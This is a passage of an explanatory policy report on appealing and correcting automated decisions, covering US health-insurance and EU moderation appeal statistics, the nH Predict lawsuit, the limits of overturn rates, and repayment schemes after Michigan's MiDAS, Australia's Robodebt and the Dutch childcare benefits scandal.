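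Independent review may improve decisions even before it begins. Medicare is the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and private insurers run the part called Medicare Advantage. If one of these insurers upholds its own denial, it must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer. Insurers in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and in the Affordable Care Act (ACA) Marketplace don't have to do this.

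Large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the Marketplace, according to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) by the health policy organisation KFF. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that insurers check their own denials more carefully when they expect automatic outside review. That is plausible, but the programmes also cover different patients and treatments, which could explain some of the gap.

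### Experiments on human review and fairness

Appeals usually ask a person to check a machine's output, but this does not always improve the result. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combinations did better when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with.

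These experiments mostly tested joint decisions, whereas a real appeal can bring in new evidence. The results suggest that a reviewer contributes most when they have information the software lacks, such as the contents of Joan's payslips.

In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran a large online experiment on contesting social media moderation. They tested several forms of appeal and found that, compared with having no appeal, none made people see the automated decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, many participants objected to the use of automation itself or to inconsistent moderation, which a review of one decision cannot fix.

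In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues asked 267 people about an imaginary loan application. People thought the procedure was fairer when they could contest the decision, and felt better informed when they received explanations. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. However, in *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues found that people choosing between review processes preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer.

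The findings may differ because people expect less from a social media company than from a lender, or because the studies described the appeals differently. The studies measured people's impressions. An agency could run a polite, prompt appeal process that claimants consider fair and still leave most of its wrong outputs uncorrected.

### Results in US health insurance

Some of the best figures on actual appeals come from Medicare Advantage. Its insurers require *prior authorization*, meaning approval before treatment, for many expensive services. In KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), the figures cover the whole programme:

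| Stage in 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Denied in full or part | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
| Appealed to the insurer | About 470,000 | 11.5% of denials |
| Overturned in full or part | About 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |

Appeals therefore changed about 9% of denials, and roughly 3.6 million denials went unchallenged. The share appealed has risen from 7.5% in 2019 and varies widely by company. Patients and doctors appealed 19.9% of denials at CVS Health and 1.6% at Kaiser, which is unusual among insurers because it generally operates its own hospitals. Kaiser overturned 51% of appealed denials, and Centene overturned 95.5%.

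In KFF's newer figures, for 2025, insurers denied 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of appealed denials. These figures cover only the six largest insurers, leave out urgent appeals and weight each insurer by its number of members, so comparing them with the earlier figures doesn't show that insurers became stricter or that their denials became more accurate. Insurers published percentages without the underlying counts, so the share of denials that people appealed in 2025 is unknown.

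A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was careless. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. The patient still waited for care that the insurer eventually agreed to cover, but the remedy in that case may be to improve the request form rather than the model.

None of these figures separates denials that involved AI from those that did not. KFF thinks the typical response time of about one day partly reflects AI and electronic processing, but a fast answer could just as easily come from a simple rule. A bill before Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many decisions they made with such technology.

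### Results under the EU Digital Services Act

People contest far more decisions on social media. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports European Commission figures showing that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems over two years. Platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. Most of the disputes were about company rules. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms rather than the law.

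Some success rates are much lower than the average. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026) cites tests by HateAid, a group that supports victims of online abuse. HateAid reported illegal posts to large platforms and used the available complaint routes when the platforms refused to act. Its internal complaints succeeded 24% of the time in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The tests concern one kind of content and do not contradict the Commission's 30% average, but they suggest that people who want a harmful post removed may succeed less often.

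A user who loses can go to one of the out-of-court bodies. Hughes (2026) notes in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that these must be independent and either free or very cheap. They also have a 90-day limit. Eder and colleagues report that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of proceedings concluded in 2025. Many of these findings resulted from missing information. When User Rights reviewed the legal substance of a case, the platform's assessment failed 72.1% of the time. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they are reporting on their own employer.

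Appeals Centre Europe, a similar body, separates the two kinds of decision more clearly. In 2025 it made more than 7,000 default decisions because it could not review the content, and about 3,000 decisions on content it could review. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026 and six services, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could see the content (52% for content the platform had removed and 63% for content it had left up). The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* reports that the centre considered YouTube the least cooperative platform. YouTube disputed the findings because the centre had not reviewed all the content. YouTube's objection is fair for default decisions, which penalise a lack of cooperation and do not establish that the platform made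 a mistake.

Winning a case may also change nothing, because the decisions are not binding. User Rights found that its complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok, 53% against LinkedIn and fewer than 7% against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. These figures include both early concessions by the platform and decisions that it carried out. Two people with equally strong complaints before the same reviewer could therefore have very different chances of getting their posts back, depending on the platform.

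Platforms use AI heavily in moderation, so many of the contested decisions probably began with an automated flag. The reversal figures do not show how many did, and they cannot show whether software makes more mistakes than human moderators.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

nH Predict is a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Its maker, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group, the parent company of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. In the *Class Action Complaint* (2023), which reached a federal court in Minnesota on 14 November 2023, the estates of two Medicare Advantage members accused UnitedHealth of using nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care. They alleged that the company knew the tool had "a 90% error rate".

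One of the eight plaintiffs in the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth covered his nursing care for less than three weeks that July and then stopped, although his physical therapist's notes described weakness and paralysis. UnitedHealth rejected his appeals, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

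Another plaintiff, Glennette Kell, could not walk when UnitedHealth ended her coverage in September 2023. She appealed to an outside reviewer and won on 27 September, but a second denial letter had arrived the day before. She lost her next two appeals and paid about $10,000 herself. The outside reviewer could restore her benefit for the disputed period but could not stop the insurer from issuing another denial. The plaintiffs allege that repeated denials were company policy, which UnitedHealth denies.

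The plaintiffs say that the tool, nH Predict, compares each patient with a database of six million others, and that staff had to keep nursing stays within 1% of its projections or face discipline. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* traces the 1% target to internal documents reported by the health news outlet STAT. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth refused to show patients their nH Predict reports, saying the information was proprietary, which would mean patients were appealing without the evidence they most needed.

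#### The company's reply

A naviHealth spokesperson responded that the lawsuit had no merit and that the company did not use the model to make coverage determinations, The Hospitalist reported. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that nH Predict helps staff, patients and families plan for discharge, for example by arranging home care in time. According to the memorandum, care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve coverage but not deny it, and they refer doubtful cases to a doctor, who applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict.

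Even on this account, the tool has some influence. Coordinators use it to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care, and a review can lead to a referral and then a denial. If the tool predicts too short a period of care, that review could happen earlier. UnitedHealth responds that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgement. The central factual dispute is whether doctors merely receive cases at a time based partly on the tool's prediction, or in practice follow its projected date.

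#### Where the 90% came from

The plaintiffs alleged, "upon information and belief", that patients who appeal win more than 90% of the time, either inside the company or before a federal administrative judge. They argued that this showed the "blatant inaccuracy" of the nH Predict model, but they did not test its predictions against patients' actual needs.

That inference has several problems. The 90% figure covers only denials that someone appealed, and the plaintiffs do not show that nH Predict played a part in each of them. The tool estimates length of stay, so its error would normally be the difference between predicted and necessary days, which a reversed denial does not measure. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegation and says the figure appears to come from data on the whole Medicare Advantage market. The figure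 also fits poorly with the experiences of plaintiffs Gene Lokken, Carol Clemens and Frank Perry, who lost one appeal after another.

The allegation that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal has a similar weakness, because the plaintiffs took the figure from a KFF study of the 2021 ACA Marketplace, a different programme. KFF's 2024 figure of 11.5% is for a more relevant population, although it covers all insurers and all kinds of prior authorization.

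A 2024 US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). This is better evidence of a change than the 90% figure because it compares the same insurer before and after. But naviHealth took over reviewing these claims when it introduced the tool, so the increase could reflect new staff, new targets or stricter policies as well as nH Predict.

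#### What the court has decided

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. Both concern whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. Either side could win these claims whether or not nH Predict's predictions are accurate.

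The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgement. The company does not have to disclose the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind it. The court postponed deciding whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its answer at a hearing on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026). The plaintiffs had opposed the amendment in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), arguing that the company was more than a year late in raising a "filed-rate" defence, which generally bars damages that would amount to changing a price filed with a regulator. By the time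 of the hearing, the case was nearly three years old, with no class certified and no ruling on whether nH Predict had caused any denials.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100 of them, and reviewers overturn 80. The overturn rate is 80%, but even if the reviewers are always right, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 8% to 98%, because nobody has checked the other 900. If all of those were correct, 80 denials were wrong, or 8%. If all of them were wrong, the total is 980, or 98%.

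In general, if *a* is the share of denials that people appeal, *o* is the overturn rate and *w* is the share of unappealed denials that are wrong, then:

error rate = *a* × *o* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

Appeals data show how often people appeal and how often they win, but not how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. With KFF's figures for 2024, the error rate among Medicare Advantage denials could be anywhere from about 9% to 98%. The figures in the nH Predict complaint, a 90% overturn rate and a 0.2% appeal rate, would narrow the range even less, to between 0.18% and 99.98%.

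*w* may differ from *o* because people do not choose at random whether to appeal. Patients with strong cases and helpful doctors are more likely to appeal, which would make *w* lower than *o*. But people who are very ill or who never understood the denial letter may have equally strong cases and not appeal. The only reliable way to estimate *w* is to check some of the denials that nobody challenged.

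If a random audit of the 900 unappealed denials finds that 15% were wrong, that adds about 135 errors to the 80 that appeals revealed, for an estimated error rate of 21.5% (215 out of 1,000). If reviewers checked 200 of the 900 and found 30 wrong, the 95% range for the overall error rate would be roughly 18% to 25%, far narrower than the 8% to 98% range from appeals alone.

Reviewers' mistakes and late evidence make it harder to count errors from reversals. Suppose 40 of the 80 reversals relied on documents the insurer did not have when it made its original decisions. Those patients were entitled to care, but the insurer had applied its rule correctly to the file it had. An auditor measuring patients' losses should include these cases, while one testing the software should record them separately. Neither count covers wrongful approvals, because patients do not appeal them.

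An overturn rate also makes a poor target. Suppose the insurer introduces a simpler form and 300 people appeal instead of 100. Many of the new cases are weak, so reviewers overturn 110 denials in total. The overturn rate falls from 80% to 37%, although the original decisions are the same and 30 more people get the care they were owed. A manager could also lower the rate by telling reviewers to uphold more denials.

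A more useful measure is the share of wrong denials that appeals correct. In the original example, appeals fixed 80 of an estimated 215 errors, or 37%. The simpler form would raise that to 51%. Even then, 105 patients with wrong denials would get nothing unless the insurer looked for them.

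## How can an organisation find and repay people who never complained?

To repay people who never appealed, an organisation has to search its own past decisions for people it may have harmed. This lookback review depends on *proactive outreach*, which means contacting those people without waiting for a complaint. Governments tried to make large-scale repayments after automated benefit systems went wrong in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, and they returned a great deal of money, much of it years late.

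### How a lookback review works

Suppose Joan Hartley's agency learns that an update last March broke its record matching. Something has to trigger a review, such as a run of similar appeals, a failed audit, a warning from the provider or a court ruling. The agency should decide in advance what triggers a review and who can start one, because a manager who has to defend the expense during a scandal will be tempted to wait for more evidence.

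The pressure to find and repay people often comes from outside the organisation. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 disputes and found that when a system did tangible harm to identifiable people, those people usually started the challenge themselves. The researchers found some cases by searching for words such as "lawsuit" and "protest", so they would probably have missed reviews that an organisation began quietly on its own.

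The agency first pauses automatic suspensions to stop the harm, then works out whom the fault affected. In this invented example, its logs contain 30,000 scores since the update, of which 2,000 led to a suspension. In 600 of those cases, the file contains wages from an employer the claimant never declared. These 600 people are the most likely victims, but the agency should search more widely. A claimant with a stranger's wages on file might have scored 75, just short of automatic suspension, and then lost the benefit after a caseworker reviewed the case. Others may have withdrawn their claims when the agency asked for more documents.

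Next, the agency decides each case again without the faulty output. For Joan, this means removing the stranger's wages and applying the benefit rules to what is left. Just running the repaired software would not fix the other problem, the rule of suspending people on a score alone.

Other bodies may also have to reopen decisions that followed from the first one. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities placed children from some of the families in foster care. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (September 2026) reported that a promised re-examination of all these children's files was on hold.

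The agency can then contact people and pay them. Its own accounts show the $1,800 Joan is missing, so it can send her the money at once and explain afterwards. It has to ask her about her late fees and loan interest, which those accounts don't show.

The last step is to check whom the search missed. The agency can investigate a random sample of the cases the search left out, or compare its list with an independent one. Suppose a local advice charity has separately recorded 50 people affected by the same fault, and 40 of them are among the 600 the agency found. The search seems to catch about 80% of victims, so the true total is about 750 and the agency has missed about 150. Ecologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate fish populations. It will give too low a total if the people who seek advice are also the easiest for the agency to find.

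### Records the organisation needs beforehand

| Record | Why the review needs it |
|---|---|
| Each output, with its date, inputs and system version | To list everyone who received an output from the faulty version |
| What staff or software did next | To separate people who lost money from people whom a caseworker protected |
| Sums withheld, demanded or collected | To calculate what the organisation can repay without a claim |
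| Other bodies that received the output | To correct copies and reopen linked decisions |
| Current contact and bank details | To deliver the explanation and the money |

If the provider holds some of these records, the deployer needs a contractual right to obtain them. Both parties also have to keep their records long enough. A provider that deletes its logs after 12 months can't help with a fault discovered in the second year.

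Files not designed for review are slow to use. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) contains the Dutch government's answers to questions from the lower house of parliament about its recovery operation. Parents' files range from a few dozen pages to more than a thousand. Staff had to black out parts of each file before releasing it, and the process took an average of 91 days in 2025 and 45 in early 2026.

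### Why a letter is often not enough

A letter works only if the recipient still lives at the address, opens post from the agency and understands what the letter is about. For many of the people a review is meant to find, at least one of these conditions isn't met.

Some people who never complained may be hard to find because they have moved. At the end of 2025, about 360 Dutch parents were still waiting for a full assessment, according to *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026), the responsible state secretary's progress report on the recovery operation. Some had left no new address, and others had not responded, although staff had phoned at different times and sent cards asking them to call back. These parents had applied for compensation, so they should have been easier to reach than people who never came forward.

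Others receive the letter but cannot act on it without help. Palmen reports that a large share of affected parents can't get through the process alone, often because of weak digital skills, mental health problems, low literacy or a language barrier. A telephone line run by a support group for victims gets noticeably busier whenever the government sends out letters, because parents ring to ask what the letters mean.

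People whom an agency has wrongly accused of fraud may also distrust anything it sends. Dutch parents who want compensation for further losses can use the ministry's website or go to SGH, a foundation that listens to their story and calculates the damage. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four in five choose the foundation, although its offers take about three times as long. They may do so because they distrust the ministry, or simply because they prefer talking to a person.

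An organisation has to contact people who do not know they are entitled to help. The Dutch tax authority, the recovery organisation and municipalities shared data once to identify children of affected parents who had fallen behind on payments, since young people with debts seldom ask for help. Municipalities then contacted them. The 150 municipalities surveyed in September 2025 had reached an average of 56% of the young people previously unknown to them. That is a good result for such a group, but more than two in five had still not been reached. An agency should therefore plan several attempts by different means, and measure its outreach by the number of people paid rather than letters sent.

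### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. It searched claims for signs of fraud and accused people of it, and Bridge Michigan reports that its designers meant it to operate without human oversight. The state took people's wages, tax refunds and other assets to recover the supposed debts, according to the State of Michigan (2022).

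Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's figure of 92%, which is based on appeals, only 8% of which confirmed fraud. That is an overturn rate, which can differ widely from the error rate. But when the agency reviewed its automated accusations, 93% were wrong. Michigan Public's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (2017) put the number of people wrongly accused at more than 20,000. If the 92% and 93% figures cover similar cases, people who did not appeal were about as likely to be innocent as those who did.

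The first count was also far too low. Another 30,000 accusations from the same period were still awaiting an audit in December 2016, according to Boing Boing (2016). The University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy (2024) puts the eventual number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

Many people who never complained had no fair chance to object. The auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give proper notice to people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. The fines had built up in a fund, and Boing Boing reported that the legislature had used it to balance the state budget.

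Victims sued in 2015, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in the summer of 2022 that they could receive compensation, and the state agreed that October to pay $20 million. Split equally among 40,000 people, this would be $500 each, but the settlement did not cover everyone. Michigan Public (2022) reported that eligibility depended on when the state first took money from a person. The Ford School calculates that those who qualified would get back more than the agency had wrongly claimed, after a wait of nearly nine years. The state later awarded a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, almost four times the settlement amount.

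### Australia's Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government compared benefit claims with tax records to find people it thought it had overpaid. The scheme, known as Robodebt, relied on income averaging. Suppose a man is out of work and receives benefits for half the year, then earns A$26,000 in the other half. Averaging his pay over all 26 fortnights makes it look as if he earned A$1,000 in each one, even when he earned nothing. The government would then demand that he repay benefits he had been entitled to.

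Calculating these debts by averaging was unlawful, so the government could identify them by the method used and did not have to investigate each person's earnings. A settlement still required a class action, which was filed in November 2019. A year later the government agreed to repay A$751 million plus A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. RNZ (2025) reports that the A$112 million went to 400,000 people, which is an average of A$280 each. The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal* gives a much larger total of A$1.76 billion in forgiven debts, probably because it includes debts the government cancelled before collecting them.

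The Federal Court approved the settlement in 2021. In July 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, published its report. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by the attorney-general in InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025). Chronicle.lu reports that the commission also found that the scheme had caused multiple suicides. The victims' lawyers used new evidence from the inquiry to appeal the first settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

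This second payment goes only to people who registered for it. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* explains that the agency sent notices in November 2025 by post, email, text message or online inbox, whichever each person preferred. Registration closed on 6 March 2026, with late registrations accepted until 15 May. The court approved the settlement on 23 June. People who chose a fixed sum can expect it between October 2026 and March 2027. Payments based on an individual assessment will start in mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

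The agency knew whom to notify, so it could probably have paid a fixed sum to everyone whose bank details were up to date. About 450,000 people were in the class action, and an equal split would have given each about A$1,050. Requiring registration leaves more money for people who register, but they are not necessarily the people Robodebt harmed most.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to give risk scores to applications for childcare benefit. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff checked the applications with the highest scores. Much of the harm came afterwards, when officials demanded whole years of benefit back over small mistakes, wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and refused them affordable repayment plans.

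In December 2020 the government promised every affected parent at least €30,000. Parents had to apply by the end of 2023, and 69,577 did. They went through a quick first test and then a full assessment, in which a caseworker examined each year and listened to the parent's account. By the end of 2025, the recovery organisation had recognised 43,753 parents as victims. About 60% of them received exactly €30,000, and the average payment was about €40,400.

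The quick test missed about 14,740 of the parents whom the organisation eventually recognised, or one in three. Palmen explains that the full assessment allowed more time and information. Another 5,286 applicants gave up after failing the quick test. Of the roughly 35,000 who failed it and continued, 42% turned out to be victims. If those who gave up had succeeded at the same rate, about 2,200 of them would have been owed at least €30,000. The real number is probably lower, since people with weak cases had more reason to stop.

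The operation was also slow. Courts ordered the organisation 17,937 times to reach a decision by a set date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines. By the end of 2025 it had paid €59 million in penalties for late decisions. Parents who had lost a job, a home or their health could ask for more. Nearly 20,000 had applied by March 2026, but only about 3,300 cases were complete. In September, SGH was finishing about 300 cases a month and needed to finish at least 675 a month to meet the government's target of the end of 2027.

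The government had spent about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025 and had budgeted €11.3 billion in all. The money covers much more than the basic compensation, which came to about €1.7 billion. Public bodies also wrote off €1.06 billion of debt so that parents would not have to hand their compensation straight to creditors. Payments of up to €10,000 had gone to 115,368 children.

More claims may follow. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, parliamentary questions by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026).

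### Rule-based systems and learned models

MiDAS and Robodebt were rule-based automation, in which software applied rules that people had written. The Dutch authority used a learned model to choose whom to check, but most of what happened next resulted from officials' decisions and strict repayment rules. None of the three used the kind of AI that powers chatbots.

The lessons still apply to newer systems, because the loss does not depend on how the software reached its answer. Joan would owe the same rent whether a formula or a neural network had produced her score. A review of either system has to find the affected cases, decide them again and get money to people who may not be expecting it.

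A learned model makes the review harder. Once the Australian government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could search for every debt based on averaging. A fault in a learned model may raise thousands of scores by different amounts, so the agency has to re-score the cases or investigate them one at a time. Re-scoring also requires the old version of the model for comparison, and the provider may have withdrawn it.

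A biased model can also lead to an accurate finding. Suppose the Dutch model selected a mother for a check partly because of her nationality, and the check correctly found that she had been overpaid by €200. A review limited to wrong decisions would miss her case, although the authority had singled her out unfairly.

### Automatic repayment or an application

The Dutch recovery operation includes schemes of both kinds, which allows a rough comparison with Robodebt's second settlement.

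| Scheme | What a person has to do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch payments for unfair treatment over housing, healthcare and child benefits | Nothing, because the organisation identifies those entitled | About 4,800 people paid by the end of 2025 for wrongly refused payment plans, after a start early that year |
| Main Dutch childcare scheme | Apply by the end of 2023 | 69,577 applied and 43,753 qualified |
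| Dutch payments of €10,000 to former partners | Answer an invitation, or apply without one during a six-month window | 7,091 decided and 5,261 paid by the end of 2025 |
| Robodebt's second settlement | Register by 6 March 2026, or 15 May if late | First payments due from October 2026 |

Automatic payment reaches people who would never have filled in a form, but only if the organisation has their names, and official lists can be incomplete. In the former partners' scheme, 3,791 people came forward when the organisation let them apply without an invitation. Not all of them will have qualified, but invitations alone would have missed any who did.

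An application can also reveal losses that are not in the organisation's accounts, such as Joan's late fees. But it favours people with time, confidence and good paperwork. Suppose an agency owes 10,000 people $500 each, and 2,000 of them also have other losses. If the agency has working bank details for 90% of the 10,000, automatic payment will reach 9,000 people. If it requires a form and 40% return it, it will pay only 4,000, and some of the 2,000 with the largest losses will get nothing.

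The two methods work best together. The organisation can immediately repay what its records show it owes and invite claims for the rest, as long as people who accept the first payment can still claim more. It also has to check that the payments do not harm the people who receive them. For example, Robodebt payments are tax-free and do not count as income for benefit purposes, but if people save the money, those savings can still affect their entitlement.

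### Objections

The most obvious objection is cost, and the Dutch figures partly support it. The recovery organisation had 2,320 full-time-equivalent staff in January 2025. A board member of SGH said that its method cost more than planned, partly because the ministry wanted extensive documentary proof of losses. However, much of that expense came from assessing years of damage to people's lives, whereas an agency that found the error in Joan's case after two months would owe her about $2,000. Refunds also differ from ordinary expenses because the organisation had no right to the money.

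Another objection is that default payments will go to people who suffered no harm. Seven people involved in the Dutch assessments told the newspaper NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) also reports their claims that senior officials ignored internal warnings and that real victims got help later as a result. The ministry did not expressly deny the findings but said it could not make a sound estimate without reassessing every file. It does not plan to ask for the money back.

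Whether to check each case first depends partly on the size of the payment. If *u* is the share of recipients who suffered no harm, *p* is the payment and *c* is the cost of checking one case, then paying without a check is cheaper when:

*u* × *p* < *c*

If a payment is $1,800 and a check costs $300, paying by default is cheaper as long as fewer than one recipient in six is unharmed. If the NRC figure is right, 46% of recognised Dutch parents were unharmed, and at €30,000 each, the mistaken payments averaged about €13,700 per recognised parent. A reliable check would have saved money at any price below that. The Dutch organisation did check nearly every case, so it seems to have paid for both the checks and the mistaken payments.

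The formula leaves out the harm people suffer while they wait, and that harm is a reason to pay early. Setting the default payment at each person's recorded loss is a better answer to the objection. Anyone the agency took nothing from then receives nothing, and people gain little by making false claims. A large flat sum is simpler to announce, but it attracts claims from people who lost nothing and makes every decision about who qualifies much more contentious.

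Tracing people also raises privacy concerns. To find someone who has moved, an agency may need data from a tax office or a local council, and the person may already have been harmed by official data-sharing. A letter that mentions a fraud accusation could reach a former partner or a new tenant. The agency can reduce these risks by requesting only contact details, using them only to reach the person and deleting them afterwards. In its first message, the agency can say only that it may owe the person money, then give the details once it has confirmed their identity. The Dutch data-sharing on young people with debts had a specific basis in the law on municipal debt assistance and happened only once. Some people will still object, and they should be able to refuse further contact without losing the money.

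Lawyers may also warn that contacting victims amounts to admitting liability and will invite lawsuits. Pi, Lichner and colleagues identified denying responsibility as one of six kinds of institutional response. The warning is reasonable where the facts are unclear, but an organisation can correct a decision and return money without admitting negligence. Once it has confirmed a fault, silence offers little protection, because its records may come out in court or in an inquiry. Michigan contested the *Bauserman* case for seven years before it paid. In Australia, evidence that emerged after the first settlement cost the government a further A$475 million.

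## What can communities do when harm is spread across many people?

Some wrong outputs are hard to recognise from a single case. iTutorGroup, the tutoring company mentioned earlier, turned away more than 200 older applicants. The EEOC (2022), the US agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, accused it of programming its recruitment software to reject them automatically. The cut-off was 55 for women and 60 for men. HR Dive reports that one woman discovered something was wrong by applying twice. The software rejected her first application at once. About a day later she sent the same application with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview.

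The company agreed to pay $365,000 to rejected applicants aged 40 and over, according to Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023). Split equally among 200 people, that would be about $1,800 each. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes that the company denied all the allegations.

The woman's experiment worked because a single input decided the outcome. Suppose instead that hiring software ignores dates of birth but marks down people who finished their education long ago. It rejects 60% of older applicants and 40% of equally qualified younger ones. Changing a birth date would make no difference, and a rejected older applicant could not tell whether she would have been rejected without the penalty. The harm is visible only when the two rates are compared, so somebody has to collect many people's results.

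### Finding a pattern in pooled reports

Public databases of AI incidents are not designed for harm spread across many people. They rely heavily on news stories, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that a rising incident count may reflect growing media interest instead of growing harm. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that reports from individuals can uncover harms, but that someone has to aggregate the reports before anyone can act on them.

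*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this for complaints about a single system. Each report has to include some facts about the person, such as age or district. The method also needs a reference population of everyone eligible to complain, such as all the people who applied for a loan. It compares a group's share of the reports with its share of that population.

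Suppose that people with very common surnames make up 20% of claimants at Joan Hartley's agency. The agency decides to investigate any group that files more than 1.5 times its expected share of complaints, which for this group means more than 30%. It wants to check after every complaint, but repeating an ordinary statistical test that often would raise too many false alarms.

One test that Dai and colleagues recommend avoids this problem by treating the evidence as a series of bets. The agency starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that each new complaint will come from someone with a common surname. At one possible bet size, a complaint from the group multiplies the money by 1.35 and any other complaint multiplies it by 0.85. If the group's true share is 30%, these gains and losses balance on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches $200 is at most 1 in 200. The agency can therefore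 track 20 groups with a separate $1 for each, flag any group whose money reaches $200, and keep the overall chance of a false alarm to 10% or less. If half of all complaints came from people with common surnames, the money would typically reach $200 after about 80 complaints. The full method also adjusts the bet size as reports arrive.

Dai and colleagues first tried their tests on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They looked for any of 29 age and sex groups with more than twice its expected share of reports. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 by 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 by 8 May, after 241. Published studies later confirmed that young men were the most affected group. However, the researchers knew in hindsight to look for myocarditis.

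The other demonstration used 2019 mortgage data from three large US lenders. The researchers looked for groups that lenders refused unusually often despite healthy debt levels. They used real refusals but simulated the complaints, under different assumptions about who would complain. The table gives averages for the betting test. "True risk" compares the first flagged group's rate of such refusals with the average rate.

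| Who complains | Complaints needed at 1.2 times the expected share | True risk | Complaints needed at 1.8 times | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy debt levels | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with unhealthy debt levels | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test correctly identified groups at higher risk even when most complaints came from the wrong people. A stricter threshold required many times more complaints, so Dai and colleagues suggest starting with a low threshold and raising it. A higher refusal rate does not prove discrimination, because lenders consider more than debt.

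### Uneven and false reports

Some groups complain more readily than others, so a large share of complaints does not always mean a large share of harm. Dai and colleagues handle this with a simple bound. If a group files at least β times its expected share of reports, and its ratio of reports to actual harms is at most *b* times the average, then:

true relative risk ≥ β / *b*

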